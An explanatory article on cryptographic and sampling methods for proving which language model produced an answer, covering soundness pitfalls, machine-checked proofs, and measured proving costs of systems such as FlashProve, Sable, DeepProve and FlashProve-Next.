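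Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v).

Suppose the table holds the numbers 1 to 5 and the provider looked up 3, 3 and 5. The left side is 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5), and the right side is 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5). If the provider used 6 instead of 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 6), and no choice of counts on the right could make the two sides equal. The verifier picks Z at random after the provider has committed to the lookups and the counts, then compares the sums at that one value.

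Checking the result of a division or square root is often easier than following the calculation. To divide v by B, the provider supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and proves that v = qB + r and that r is between 0 and B − 1. Wang similarly checks the square root in normalization, a step that rescales a row of numbers by their typical size. If the average of the squares is 12, the method adds 1 for numerical stability and takes the whole-number square root of 13. The provider supplies 3 and proves that 3² ≤ 13 < 4².

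### Letting a hash ask the questions

In the checks described so far, the verifier draws random numbers and the provider responds. Such a conversation would be awkward for a service with millions of users, and it would convince only the person who drew the numbers. The Fiat–Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986, replaces the verifier's side with a hash function H:

question i = H(claim, message 1, …, message i).

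The messages are everything the provider has sent so far, including its commitments. If the provider changes a single number in its record, all the later questions change too, so it can't fit a false product to a known question, as with the row (48, 48). The user recomputes the hashes when checking the file.

The provider can still retry in private, altering something harmless and computing new questions until it gets ones that suit it. If each hash computation gives a false claim at most an ε chance of passing, then Q computations give it at most about a Qε chance. *Sable* reports an ε of 2⁻¹⁰³, which includes the effect of a puzzle that adds computation to every attempt. A provider that computed 2⁶⁰ hashes, about a billion billion, would have at most about a 1 in 9 trillion chance.

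Developers also divide the proof of a large model into pieces, and then have to connect them. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a separate proof for each layer. The proofs for neighboring layers contain the same hash of the values that pass between those layers, so a provider can't swap the values. The chance of error adds up over the pieces, but the total for a 32-layer model is only about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. Wang instead merges the pieces by proving that two smaller proofs are valid, then repeating this with the resulting proofs until one remains. The size of the final proof doesn't depend on the size of the model.

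### The exact claim

A valid proof establishes a mathematical statement: a certain integer function F, with the committed weights W, gives the output y for the input x. With random sampling, there is also a seed r, so the claim is

y = F(W, x, r), and W matches the published commitment.

*Sable* also includes in the statement to be proved the temperature, the maximum length and the tokens that end an answer. Without a stopping rule, a provider could cut an answer short and the proof would still pass, because the beginning of a correct answer is also a correct calculation. A random number from the user, together with the prompt, the settings and the commitment, determines the seed, so the provider can't choose one that gives a convenient answer. The user must also receive the complete input, including any system prompt. The user's software rejects a proof about a longer, partly hidden input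 because it proves a different statement.

Other systems prove different statements. According to *Sable*, a FlashProve proof by default covers one token, the one most likely to follow a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser rule than requiring each to be the most likely. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as if it were a shorter reply. So a user with a valid proof still needs to know which statement it proves.

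These statements don't cover which computer did the work or when. Even if a small model drafted the answer, an exact rule for choosing tokens rejects wrong guesses, so the text is the one F gives.

### The gap between the stand-in and the served model

Most providers serve a floating-point model, not F. The two usually choose the same next token. In *Sable*, the stand-in for Qwen2.5-32B had the same top choice as the 16-bit original at 86.3 percent of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. If disagreements were independent, two versions that agree this often would produce the same 20-token reply about 5 percent of the time. The two versions probably agree more often on a model's own replies, because the next word in someone else's text is harder to predict.

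A provider can close the gap by serving F itself, and *Sable* assumes that it does. The proof then covers exactly what the customer receives, but F differs slightly from the model the developer trained. At a temperature above 0, F never picks a token that is less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the most likely one. On rare inputs, an intermediate value becomes too large, so F has no defined result and an honest provider has no proof to send. A user who has the weights can confirm such a failure, but a customer of a closed model can't distinguish it from a refusal to prove a false claim.

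An honest provider can fail far more often if it keeps serving the floating-point model and proves F afterward. Song points out that the two models' outputs diverge on long texts and wherever two tokens are almost tied. When F gives a different token from the one the customer received, no valid proof exists. These failures can also undermine zero knowledge, because they depend on hidden values inside the model. A customer who sends enough requests and notes which ones come back without a proof learns something about those values, even if the proofs themselves reveal nothing. For the same reason, Song requires that a proof's size and arrival time not depend on secrets.

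FlashProve-Next tries to avoid using a stand-in for the model being served. The provider runs its usual floating-point model and records the inputs and outputs of its operations. The proof then compares each selected operation's recorded output with the exact result for the recorded inputs, and accepts it if the difference is within a limit for that operation's rounding error. Since each comparison starts from the provider's own recorded values, rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. Song aims for an honest service to fail to produce a proof for at most about one response in a million. The resulting claim is weaker, because any change to the computation that stays within the rounding limits also passes.

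### How a false proof can pass

The mathematics above protects the user only if the proof contains every equation it needs. Developers call a system without enough equations under-constrained. Under the division rule above, an honest provider dividing 1,253 by 100 supplies the quotient 12 and the remainder 53. If the developer forgot to require that the remainder be less than 100, the quotient 5 and the remainder 753 would also satisfy the equation. A dishonest provider could then put wrong numbers into the calculation and get a valid proof. The user, who sees only the proof, could not tell. Xue and colleagues say that attackers have used gaps of this kind in deployed zero-knowledge systems to forge transactions.

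Developers are also tempted to remove checks to save time. Xue and colleagues studied ezkl and zkml, two programs that turn models into equations, and found that up to 48.7 percent of the equations were unnecessary because others implied them. Deleting them cut proving time by a third on average. But deleting two checks can be unsafe even when either one could be deleted alone. Suppose a proof requires that x + y = 10 and that x and y are each between 0 and 10. Each range follows from the other and the sum, so a developer can delete one of them. If both were deleted, x = −5 and y = 15 would pass. The researchers' tool deletes a check only after deriving it from the equations that remain, and it rejects circular derivations.

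Using remainders modulo p also allows some false calculations to pass. With p = 101, the product 13 × 8 = 104 leaves a remainder of 3, so a record that claims 13 × 8 = 3 satisfies the equation. The provider must therefore also prove that the numbers are too small to wrap around. This takes care because a single sum in a model can have many thousands of terms. In *Sable*, some sums in attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another, can reach about 1.07 billion, half of the p used there. The developers state limits for each equation and prove that no equation can wrap around if its numbers stay within those limits.

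Wrap-around can also affect the lookups. Modulo p, adding p copies of 1/(Z − a) gives 0, so a wrong value that occurred exactly p times would vanish from LogUp's sum. This is plausible because a long text needs about 700 billion lookups and p is only about 2 billion. *Sable* avoids this by dividing the lookups into groups of fewer than p.

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked the hashing step. Proofs that the Fiat–Shamir transform is sound usually treat the hash function as if it gave truly random answers. But a real hash function is a short program, and the computation being proved can include that program. The questions are then no longer independent of the computation. For a standard proof system based on the GKR protocol, which applies sumcheck to one layer of a calculation after another, they constructed computations whose false results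 have proofs that pass verification. Switching to another hash function isn't enough by itself, because the attack can be adapted to each one. The solution is to ensure that the computation can't evaluate the hash, for example by choosing a hash that needs more successive steps than the computation allows.

Some systems for language models also use GKR, including *Sable* for its lookups. An ordinary transformer, the design behind today's language models, doesn't contain a hash function. The danger is greater if the provider can write the description of F. *Sable* requires the user to get a fingerprint of the rules and tables from a public registry, never from the provider, who could otherwise choose its own tables. This also makes it harder to get the user to accept a specially constructed computation.

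### What machine-checked proofs cover

The arguments for soundness and zero knowledge run to many pages, and a mistake in them could go unnoticed. Some teams therefore write them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this because its AI model Claude had helped build the system, and people can find Claude's choices hard to audit.

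Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true or that the theorem expresses what users care about. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by Dalal, describes a project at the company Succinct, which had thirty pages of new arguments for adding zero knowledge to a family of proof systems. Claude wrote the main theorems and their proofs in Lean. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from the stated assumptions, but no substitute for thorough peer review. Someone still has to read the definitions, because if the Lean definition of "accepts" left out a check, Lean could correctly prove a theorem about the wrong system.

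According to *Sable*, Lean proofs cover the completeness, soundness and zero knowledge of FlashProve's protocol, but Anthropic has only tested the C++ and GPU programs that carry it out. GPU code can easily contain errors. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) describes a tool that proved 83 of 149 small example GPU programs correct and exposed 38 bugs.

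The consequences of such errors depend on where they occur. The GPU runs the provider's side of the proof. Soundness can't depend on that side being correct, because a cheating provider can write its own software. But a bug there could make an honest provider's proofs fail, or spoil the random numbers that hide the weights. On the user's side, a program checks the proof, and one missing comparison in it could let false proofs through even though every theorem in Lean is correct.

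Song labels each technical claim about FlashProve-Next by the kind of support it has, such as a Lean proof, a proof on paper, an assumption or a measurement. The 696 Lean definitions and theorems cover parts of the soundness argument, among others, and have no unfinished proofs. The claim that honest floating-point runs pass depends on the assumption that the GPU's routines stay within their rounding limits. Song tested this assumption on five models, and none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix operations exceeded the limits. For the newest and fastest version of the prover, constructing the simulator needed to establish zero knowledge is still an open problem.

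## What proving costs in measured systems

The provider spends computing time generating a proof, and the customer has to wait for the file, download it and check it. Developers usually report the provider's computing time as the proving overhead, the time spent on the proof divided by the time of the inference it covers. If a model takes 2 seconds to answer and the proof takes another 100 seconds on the same chip, the overhead is 50.

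*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) put the slowdown from zero-knowledge proofs at thousands of times and called them infeasible for large models. By November 2026, two teams had reported overheads below 100 times, one for a model with 32 billion weights and one for a model with 400 billion. Both figures depend heavily on the baseline each team used.

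### From GPT-2 to Gemma 3

*Sable* collects results from earlier systems, including zkLLM (2024). The largest model zkLLM proved was Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. A proof for 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an A100, or about 0.4 seconds per token. zkLLM also needed 986 seconds to commit to the weights, which the provider does once per model, before the first proof.

zkGPT, from 2025, ran on an ordinary processor and proved a much smaller model, OpenAI's GPT-2 with 124 million weights, in 21.8 seconds on 16 cores. Its developers put zkLLM at 15.8 seconds on the same model. They did not state how many tokens the two figures cover, so nobody can work out a cost per token from them.

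Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepProve* that neither system proved a complete answer. They describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and say zkLLM covers only certain steps, such as the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If they are right about zkLLM, a full proof of the 13-billion-weight model would have taken longer than 803 seconds. But they have a rival system to promote, and *Sable* counts the zkLLM result as a proof of the whole model.

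DeepProve covers every token of the answer by proving that the finished text is what the model would have written. A model writes one token at a time, and proving each step separately would repeat much of the calculation. DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a model from Google, so a 500-token answer takes roughly 3 minutes for GPT-2 and 6 for Gemma 3. The customer can check the proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Gailly and colleagues raised the proving rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines.

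*NanoZK* reports measurements from one server processor with 64 GB of memory, on layers much smaller than those in a usable model. The time and memory needed to prove a layer depend on its width, the number of values the model uses to represent each token. GPT-2 has a width of 768. A complete layer of width 128 took 94.2 seconds to prove. At width 256, proving only the part that compares tokens with each other took 184 seconds, and the proof of the whole layer ran out of memory.

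The figures for GPT-2 itself are projections. *NanoZK* estimates that proving one layer would take 68 seconds on a GPU, and that all 12 layers would take about 14 minutes on one GPU or 2 minutes on 12. The advantage of this design is its small proof, which would be about 83 kilobytes for all 12 layers.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's FlashProve works on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model more than 3,000 times the size of GPT-2. Maverick has 400 billion weights, but each token uses only about 17 billion of them. The prover's work grows with the number of active weights, so proving would take far more computation for a model that used all 400 billion for every token.

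At 4 bits each, the weights take up about 200 GB, more than any single GPU in the tests can hold. FlashProve keeps them in the server's main memory and sends them to the GPU in pieces about the size of a layer. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one GPU with 80 GB is enough if the server has about 290 GB of main memory. The provider can also answer several customers first, then prove all the finished texts together.

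The software's performance guide, which Razzaq summarizes, gives the speed for different batch sizes on one H100 with 24 processor cores. Each request is a window of up to 1,024 tokens. For a batch of 24 windows, the prover handles 111.23 tokens a second:

- 24 windows × 1,024 tokens = 24,576 tokens
- 24,576 tokens ÷ 111.23 tokens per second ≈ 221 seconds
- 221 seconds ÷ 24 windows ≈ 9.2 seconds of GPU time per window

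Proving a single window takes about 59 seconds, at 17.41 tokens a second. Batching therefore cuts the GPU time per window by a factor of more than six, but each customer waits almost four minutes for the proof instead of one. A batch of 64 windows is slightly faster per token, at 123.31 tokens a second, but takes nearly nine minutes, and the guide warns that it is unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB.

To measure the overhead, Anthropic compared these times with vLLM running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. The proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, which implies that vLLM needs about 3 GPU-seconds for the same 24 windows. At the heaviest load Anthropic tested, the ratio was about 94. It rises with load because a busier server shares its GPUs among more customers and spends less GPU time on each, while the GPU time for a proof stays the same.

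The provider also has to commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. The commitment covers at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests if every batch is full. One GPU would take almost five years to reach that limit. If the provider proved each request separately, the commitment would cover only 688,127 requests.

The customer downloads 6.5 MB once for the commitment and then 18.78 MB for each request. By comparison, 1,024 tokens of English text take up a few kilobytes. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one, so a customer with an ordinary computer is at little disadvantage.

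A second, slower proof checker is written in Lean. According to Pogorelec, a proof in Lean shows that this checker accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem, and the slower checker agreed with the fast one on every test proof. However, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

The rate of 111 tokens a second counts the tokens in the windows, most of which FlashProve doesn't check as output. The default proof confirms one token per window, so the batch of 24 confirms 24 tokens in 221 seconds. Confirming every token of a 500-token answer this way would require 500 proofs, which would take about 77 minutes of GPU time and fill 9.4 GB. The optional setting needs only one proof for the whole reply, under its looser rule. Neither setting checks the random sampling that most chat services use.

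The version of Maverick that FlashProve proves also differs from the 16-bit one. On two sets of Wikipedia text, the two versions had different top choices for the next token at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. According to *Sable*, Anthropic didn't test how much this affects scores on standard benchmarks.

FlashProve is still much faster than earlier work. Constantin reports that the only previous proof of the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, or about 51 seconds per token. FlashProve takes less than a hundredth of a second per token in a full batch, which is more than 5,000 times faster. Different hardware and different claims may account for part of that gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

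### Sable

*Sable*, from the company MoonMath.ai, uses a smaller model and a stricter claim, which covers the whole reply and any random sampling. The main tests used Qwen2.5-32B on one RTX PRO 6000, an Nvidia GPU with 96 GB of memory. Each text was a long prompt followed by 16 model-generated tokens.

| Texts in one proof | Proving time | Inference time | Overhead | Proof size | Price of GPU time per text |
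|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 1.86 s | 50 | 141 MB | 6.4 cents |
| Four of 4,096 tokens | 253.1 s | 5.60 s | 45 | 251 MB | 4.4 cents |
| One of 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 9.60 s | 41 | 362 MB | 28 cents |

The prices assume that the provider rents the GPU for $2.50 an hour. Four separate texts cost less to prove than one long text with the same number of tokens, because the model compares each token with every earlier token in the same text. A text of 16,384 tokens requires about four times as many comparisons as four texts of 4,096.

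GPU memory limits how much text a proof can cover. In trial runs, the GPU ran out of memory on a single text of 32,768 tokens and on eight texts of 4,096 tokens each. The proving times leave out preparation that a provider rarely does, including about 24 minutes to compile the software for a new machine and the time to commit to the weights.

A customer can check the shortest proof in 18.8 seconds on one processor core, and the longest in 40.2 seconds. The proofs do not hide the weights, so the system suits open models and auditors who can handle such large files. MoonMath.ai plans to shrink the files with a second proof, which would show that the first passes the check and could also hide the weights. So far it has built one component of that step.

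Customers would also get slightly worse answers, because the provider has to serve the integer stand-in. MoonMath.ai compared it with the 16-bit original and two common kinds of 8-bit copy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Same top choice as the original | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
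| 8-bit whole numbers (SmoothQuant) | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Integer stand-in | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The stand-in loses 1.4 points on MMLU, while the 8-bit copies lose at most 0.2. On GSM8K, all the differences are small. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model of the same size, the stand-in loses 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K.

MoonMath.ai looked for the cause by making one step of the stand-in more precise at a time. Only one of the four changes it tried helped much. That change used 12 bits instead of 8 for queries and keys, the two lists of numbers the model uses to compare tokens in attention. It removed 37 percent of the gap in a measure of how well the model predicts text, but it would also increase the proving time by an estimated 30 percent for 4,096 tokens and 68 percent for 16,384.

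### Attestable's figures

Attestable, a startup that launched on August 11, 2026, says it has made zero-knowledge proofs of language models practical, which others had considered impossible. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reviews the figures the company published for Gemma 4 31B on one H100: speeds of 53 and 77 tokens a second, proofs of 4.6 to 8.3 MB and checking times of 157 to 648 milliseconds. Attestable labels these as alpha results and names two limits it expects to remove, a 16,000-token window and integer matrix multiplication.

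The company claims that a customer could check its product's proofs in less than a second. That would be a clear advantage, since FlashProve and *Sable* need 17 seconds or more. But the company did not publish the proving time, so customers can't tell how long a proof would take to arrive, and nobody can calculate the overhead.

### The systems side by side

In the table, "tokens covered" means the length of the text in the test, and the overhead is the one that the developers reported.

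| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens covered | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Weights hidden? | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2-13B | A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | – | – | Yes | – |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 16-core CPU | 1, according to Gailly and colleagues | 21.8 s | – | – | – | – |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | – | Whole answer | 174 tokens a minute | – | 1 to 3.7 s | – | – |
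| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | – | Whole answer | 86 tokens a minute | – | 1 to 3.7 s | – | – |
| NanoZK (2026) | One layer of width 128 | One CPU | – | 94.2 s | Under 7 KB | About 1.8 s | Yes | – |
| Attestable (August 2026, company's claim) | Gemma 4 31B | H100 | Up to 16,000 | Not published | 4.6 to 8.3 MB | 0.16 to 0.65 s | – | – |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 4-bit | H100 and 24 CPU cores | 24 windows of 1,024, with one output token checked in each | 221 s | 18.78 MB per window | 17 s | Yes | 72 to 94 |
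| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 18.8 s | No | 50 |

The proof sizes differ so much partly because the systems rely on different cryptography. NanoZK's small proofs depend on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. FlashProve and *Sable* use hash functions, which lead to much larger proofs. Razzaq reports that, according to Anthropic, FlashProve's design would withstand quantum computers. That would be useful for a proof that someone may want to rely on decades later, for example in a legal dispute.

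### Why the overheads are hard to compare

The overhead is a ratio to inference time, so a slower inference program makes it smaller. The overhead of 50 for *Sable* is relative to MoonMath.ai's own program for running the integer stand-in, which takes 1.86 seconds for the test. SGLang, a widely used serving program, takes about 1.06 seconds for the same work with an 8-bit version of the model. Relative to SGLang, the same proof has an overhead of about 90.

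Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, shows the effect more strongly. Its reported overhead for 4,096 tokens is only 17, because MoonMath.ai's program generates text unusually slowly with this model. If the comparison includes only the time to read the prompt, the overhead is 41.

The amount of text that the model writes also matters. A model reads a prompt much faster than it writes an answer, but the time for a proof depends almost entirely on the total length. For Qwen3-32B, a proof of 4,096 tokens takes 121.8 seconds, and the reported overhead of 53 applies to a text with only 16 new tokens. Suppose that the model had written half of the text instead. MoonMath.ai's program writes 26.6 tokens a second for one customer and 412 for 32 customers at once, so the 2,048 new tokens would take the following amounts of time, ignoring the time to read the prompt:

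| What the model did | GPU time for inference | Overhead of the same proof |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote 16 tokens for one customer | 2.3 s | 53 |
| Wrote 2,048 tokens for one customer | 77 s | 1.6 |
| Wrote 2,048 tokens for each of 32 customers at once | 5 s per customer | 24 |

The overhead of 1.6 is for serving one customer at a time, which would waste most of a provider's GPU. The last row is closer to how a commercial service works.

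Batching also reduces the proving time per window. FlashProve's overhead of 72 applies to a batch of 24 windows. Proving a window on its own takes more than six times as much GPU time per window, so if ordinary inference time stays the same, the overhead would be about 460. It would be closer to 460 than to 72 for a provider with few requests to prove, or for a customer who wanted the proof as soon as possible.

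To adjust for size, *Sable* divides each proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights that each token uses. This gives 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve and 0.48 to 0.75 for its own proofs of Qwen2.5-32B. The comparison shows that proving has become much faster since 2024, although some of the gain comes from hardware. The RTX PRO 6000 has 3.5 times as many computing cores as zkLLM's A100, and they run faster.

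The measure works less well for mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth of its weights for each token, yet a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 84.7 seconds, only 8 percent less than for Qwen2.5-32B, which uses far more weights per token. That is 6.27 picoseconds per active weight per token. Some of the work doesn't shrink with the number of active weights, including comparing tokens with one another and committing to all 30.5 billion weights. The FlashProve test used short windows, so the comparisons took little time, and 24 windows shared each batch.

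The two November systems also prove different things. *Sable* needs less computation because it doesn't hide the weights, so of the two, only FlashProve works for customers of a closed model. For a long answer from an open model, *Sable* gives a stronger guarantee than one default FlashProve proof per token and uses much less GPU time.

### Whether anyone would pay

One objection to proofs is that customers will choose an answer without one over the same answer with one at 50 times the price. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the 4,096-token request in *Sable* costs about 0.13 cents to answer and 6.4 cents to prove. A service that handled a million such requests a day would spend about $1,300 a day on answers and $64,000 on proofs.

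Proving a million windows a day with FlashProve would keep about 107 H100s busy around the clock, while answering the requests would take the equivalent of only about 1.5. Hardly any provider would accept this for ordinary chat, and few users would wait several minutes to learn whether a reply came from the right model.

Developers of these systems mostly agree, but reply that only some answers need a proof. *NanoZK* rules out live conversation and targets medical, legal and regulatory decisions, along with later audits. The insurer that wants to show it still uses its audited model, for example, makes claim decisions that can be worth thousands of dollars and that customers usually wait days for. Adding 6.4 cents and a minute and a half to each would make little difference, although an insurer that wants to keep its model private would need a system that hides the weights.

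Some other uses need few proofs. An outside evaluator who tested a model before its release could occasionally request proofs that the provider still serves that model, which Constantin lists as a use for FlashProve. Regulators could likewise request occasional proofs that a provider's chips run only approved models.

Random spot checks can reduce the number of proofs needed, and they also work when auditors recompute answers. Suppose a provider sends 10 percent of its requests to a cheaper model, and an auditor picks 29 answers at random after customers have received them. The sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one answer from the cheaper model, for which the provider could not produce a valid proof. At 6.4 cents each, the 29 proofs would cost less than $2. If the provider sent only 1 percent of requests to the cheaper model, the auditor would need 299 proofs for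 the same chance of detection, at a cost of about $19.

Random audits, like tests on the answers, work only if the provider can't predict which answers the auditor will pick. An honest provider therefore has to be able to prove every answer, even if it proves only a few. For a system such as *Sable*, this means serving the integer stand-in to all customers and recording the settings and random numbers behind each reply. Random audits cut the cost of proving to a few dollars, but every customer still gets the slightly less accurate model.

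## Cheaper checks that give up part of the guarantee

Random audits reduce the number of proofs, but each audited answer still needs a full proof, which takes dozens of times as much computation as producing the answer. Several research groups have tried to reduce the computation needed for each check. Some of their methods check only part of the work, so small errors can get through. Others check nearly all of it, but the result either convinces only the customer or is reliable only if two companies don't conspire.

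### How many samples a check needs

Suppose a share σ of the steps in a computation is wrong, and a verifier checks k steps chosen at random. Each check misses the errors with probability 1 − σ, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − σ)^k.

If half of the steps are wrong, 10 random checks find an error 99.9 percent of the time. If 1 percent are wrong, 100 checks find an error only 63 percent of the time, and the verifier needs 688 to reach 99.9 percent. If only one step in a million is wrong, 100 checks miss it 99.99 percent of the time.

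Sampling is therefore good at catching a provider that runs a cheaper model, because nearly all of that model's intermediate values are wrong. It can easily miss a provider that runs the right model but alters a few values to change the answer.

The samples can also be whole requests, as in the random audits. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audits a small fraction of requests with verifiable computation to look for substituted models, quantized models and inflated token counts.

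If a hash picks which steps to check, as in most zero-knowledge proofs, the provider can retry in private until the hash picks only correct steps. If half of the steps are wrong, all 10 checks pass about once in 1,024 attempts, so a few thousand attempts would probably produce a false proof that passes. A proof without a live verifier therefore needs many more checks.

### Opening one path through the network

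Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, sample values inside the model. A neural network computes its values in layers. Each value is a weighted sum of values from the layer before, passed through a simple function φ:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i).

For example, if the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 4 and −1, and φ replaces negative sums with 0, the correct value is 5. Anyone who knows the inputs and weights can check it without running the rest of the model. The protocol, published in March 2026, builds on this:

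1. After training, someone publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The provider runs the model and combines all the intermediate values into one hash, using a tree of hashes that lets it reveal single values later. It sends this hash with the answer.
3. The verifier sends a random number, which selects one value in the output, one of the values that went into it, and so on back to the prompt.
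4. For each value on this path, the provider reveals the inputs and weights that produced it.
5. The verifier recomputes every value on the path and checks that everything revealed matches the two commitments.

The path matters because related models behave almost alike in their early layers, so checking one random value would often miss a substitution. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 short texts. The difference they measured averaged about 0.013 in the first of 32 blocks of layers and 0.267 in the last. A path crosses every layer and ends at the prompt, which the verifier already knows.

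On a consumer GPU, committing to about 50 million intermediate values of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds. The provider sent about 3.4 MB of data, roughly half of it weights, and the verifier checked this data in 12.44 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove an inference and 2.36 seconds to check the proof, which was only 183 KB.

The evidence that the check catches cheats comes from experiments. Every path distinguished the two Llama versions. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge records that fit the chat model's weights, and none of about 3.5 million paths through the forgeries came close. But the prompts had at most 10 tokens, and the test compared each suspect value with the one from an honest run, which a verifier doesn't have. A verifier also has to allow for rounding, and it is not yet clear how much a cheater could hide in that allowance if the model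 is quantized.

Even without rounding, the protocol can miss small changes. If a provider alters one value in a layer of 4,096, checking one path catches it at most once in 4,096 tries, and checking 100 paths catches it about 2.4 percent of the time. The provider saves no computation this way, because it has still run the real model. The danger is greater when the provider wants a particular answer, such as an insurer that wants to refuse a claim. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against such tampering in language models as an open problem. They argue that a low detection rate can still deter cheating if the penalty is high enough. For example, if cheating saves a tenth of a cent per answer and checking every answer catches it once in 4,096 times, a fine of more than about $4 makes it unprofitable.

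The provider reveals the values and weights on the path, so repeated checks would gradually expose a closed model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof of only the path could hide them, and Anchuri and colleagues expect it to take much less computation than a proof of the whole run. They have not yet found a secure way to replace the verifier's random number with a hash.

### Sampling the provider's ordinary run

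FlashProve-Next, by Song, an independent researcher, checks a sample of the model's operations inside a zero-knowledge proof, so it can cover closed models and hidden prompts. After the answer is complete, the provider commits to the record of its usual floating-point run. A hash then selects which operations to prove, with a higher chance for those that take more computation.

The proof rules out only bad work above a public threshold, which is 50 percent by default. Below it, a provider always passes. Lower thresholds need more samples:

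| Threshold for bad work | Samples | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The default needs 315 samples instead of 10 because Song allows for a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, and still limits the chance of a false proof to about one in a trillion. There are 105 samples each for the computation on the prompt, the computation on the generated text and the choice of tokens. The groups are separate because a long prompt can account for most of the computation. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the answer accounts for only about 5 percent, so if all the samples came from one group, a provider could use a cheaper model for the entire answer and stay far below the threshold.

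A threshold of 50 percent lets a provider substitute just under half of the tokens in every answer, but Song argues that common ways of saving money make far more of the work bad. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes all of it bad, and quantizing every matrix multiplication made 68 percent of the measured work bad, even before Song tightened the accounting. A provider that mixed two models within each answer would have to keep both in memory and could save at most half of the cost.

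Song made the rule for counting bad operations stricter after finding a way around it. Any matrix times zero is zero, so a record full of zeros passes the check on each multiplication. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, a run that skipped half of the layers saved 38 percent of the computation, but only about 0.01 percent of the computation counted as bad. An operation now also counts as bad if the operations that feed into it are bad, up to three levels back. Under this rule, the same run counts as 38 percent bad.

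That still leaves gaps, which Song declares out of scope. By Song's estimate, a run designed to satisfy the checks could avoid about 70 percent of the work on the prompt with only about 4 percent counted as bad. Nobody has measured how this would affect the answers. Providers can also ignore earlier tokens that barely influence the next one, because doing so changes the result by no more than a rounding error. On texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, this could save 19 to 37 percent of Qwen3-4B's computation even under the stricter of two versions of the check.

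So far, sampling hasn't made these proofs fast. Song's system took 450 seconds on a GPU to produce a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, even with only 153 samples, a random seed from outside the provider and a weaker security target. Anthropic's FlashProve needs 59 seconds for one window of a model that uses 17 billion weights per token. The comparison is rough because Song's system is designed to prove much more, including hidden reasoning and random sampling. A test proof for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B took 1.49 seconds, but it left the checked weights public.

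The provider also has to adopt Song's rule for choosing tokens. On Qwen3-0.6B, this rule alone slowed generation by 3.8 to 7.2 percent.

### A secret that the client keeps

For an open model, the client can avoid proofs altogether. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the Llama model of the same name, the server does the heavy matrix multiplications and the client checks them with a version of Freivalds's test.

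When a model generates a token, it multiplies each weight matrix by a single column of numbers. Freivalds's test normally saves no work in this case, because multiplying the random numbers by the matrix takes as much work as the original multiplication. But the client can do that step once, in advance. For example, if the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the secret random numbers are (2, 5), the client computes 2 × (1, 2) + 5 × (3, 4) = (17, 24), stores the result and deletes the matrix.

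Later, the server returns (22, 50) as the matrix times (6, 8). The client computes 17 × 6 + 24 × 8 = 294 and 2 × 22 + 5 × 50 = 294, so the answer passes. If the server had sent (22, 51), the second total would have been 299 and the answer would have failed. As in any version of the test, the server must not learn the random numbers in advance.

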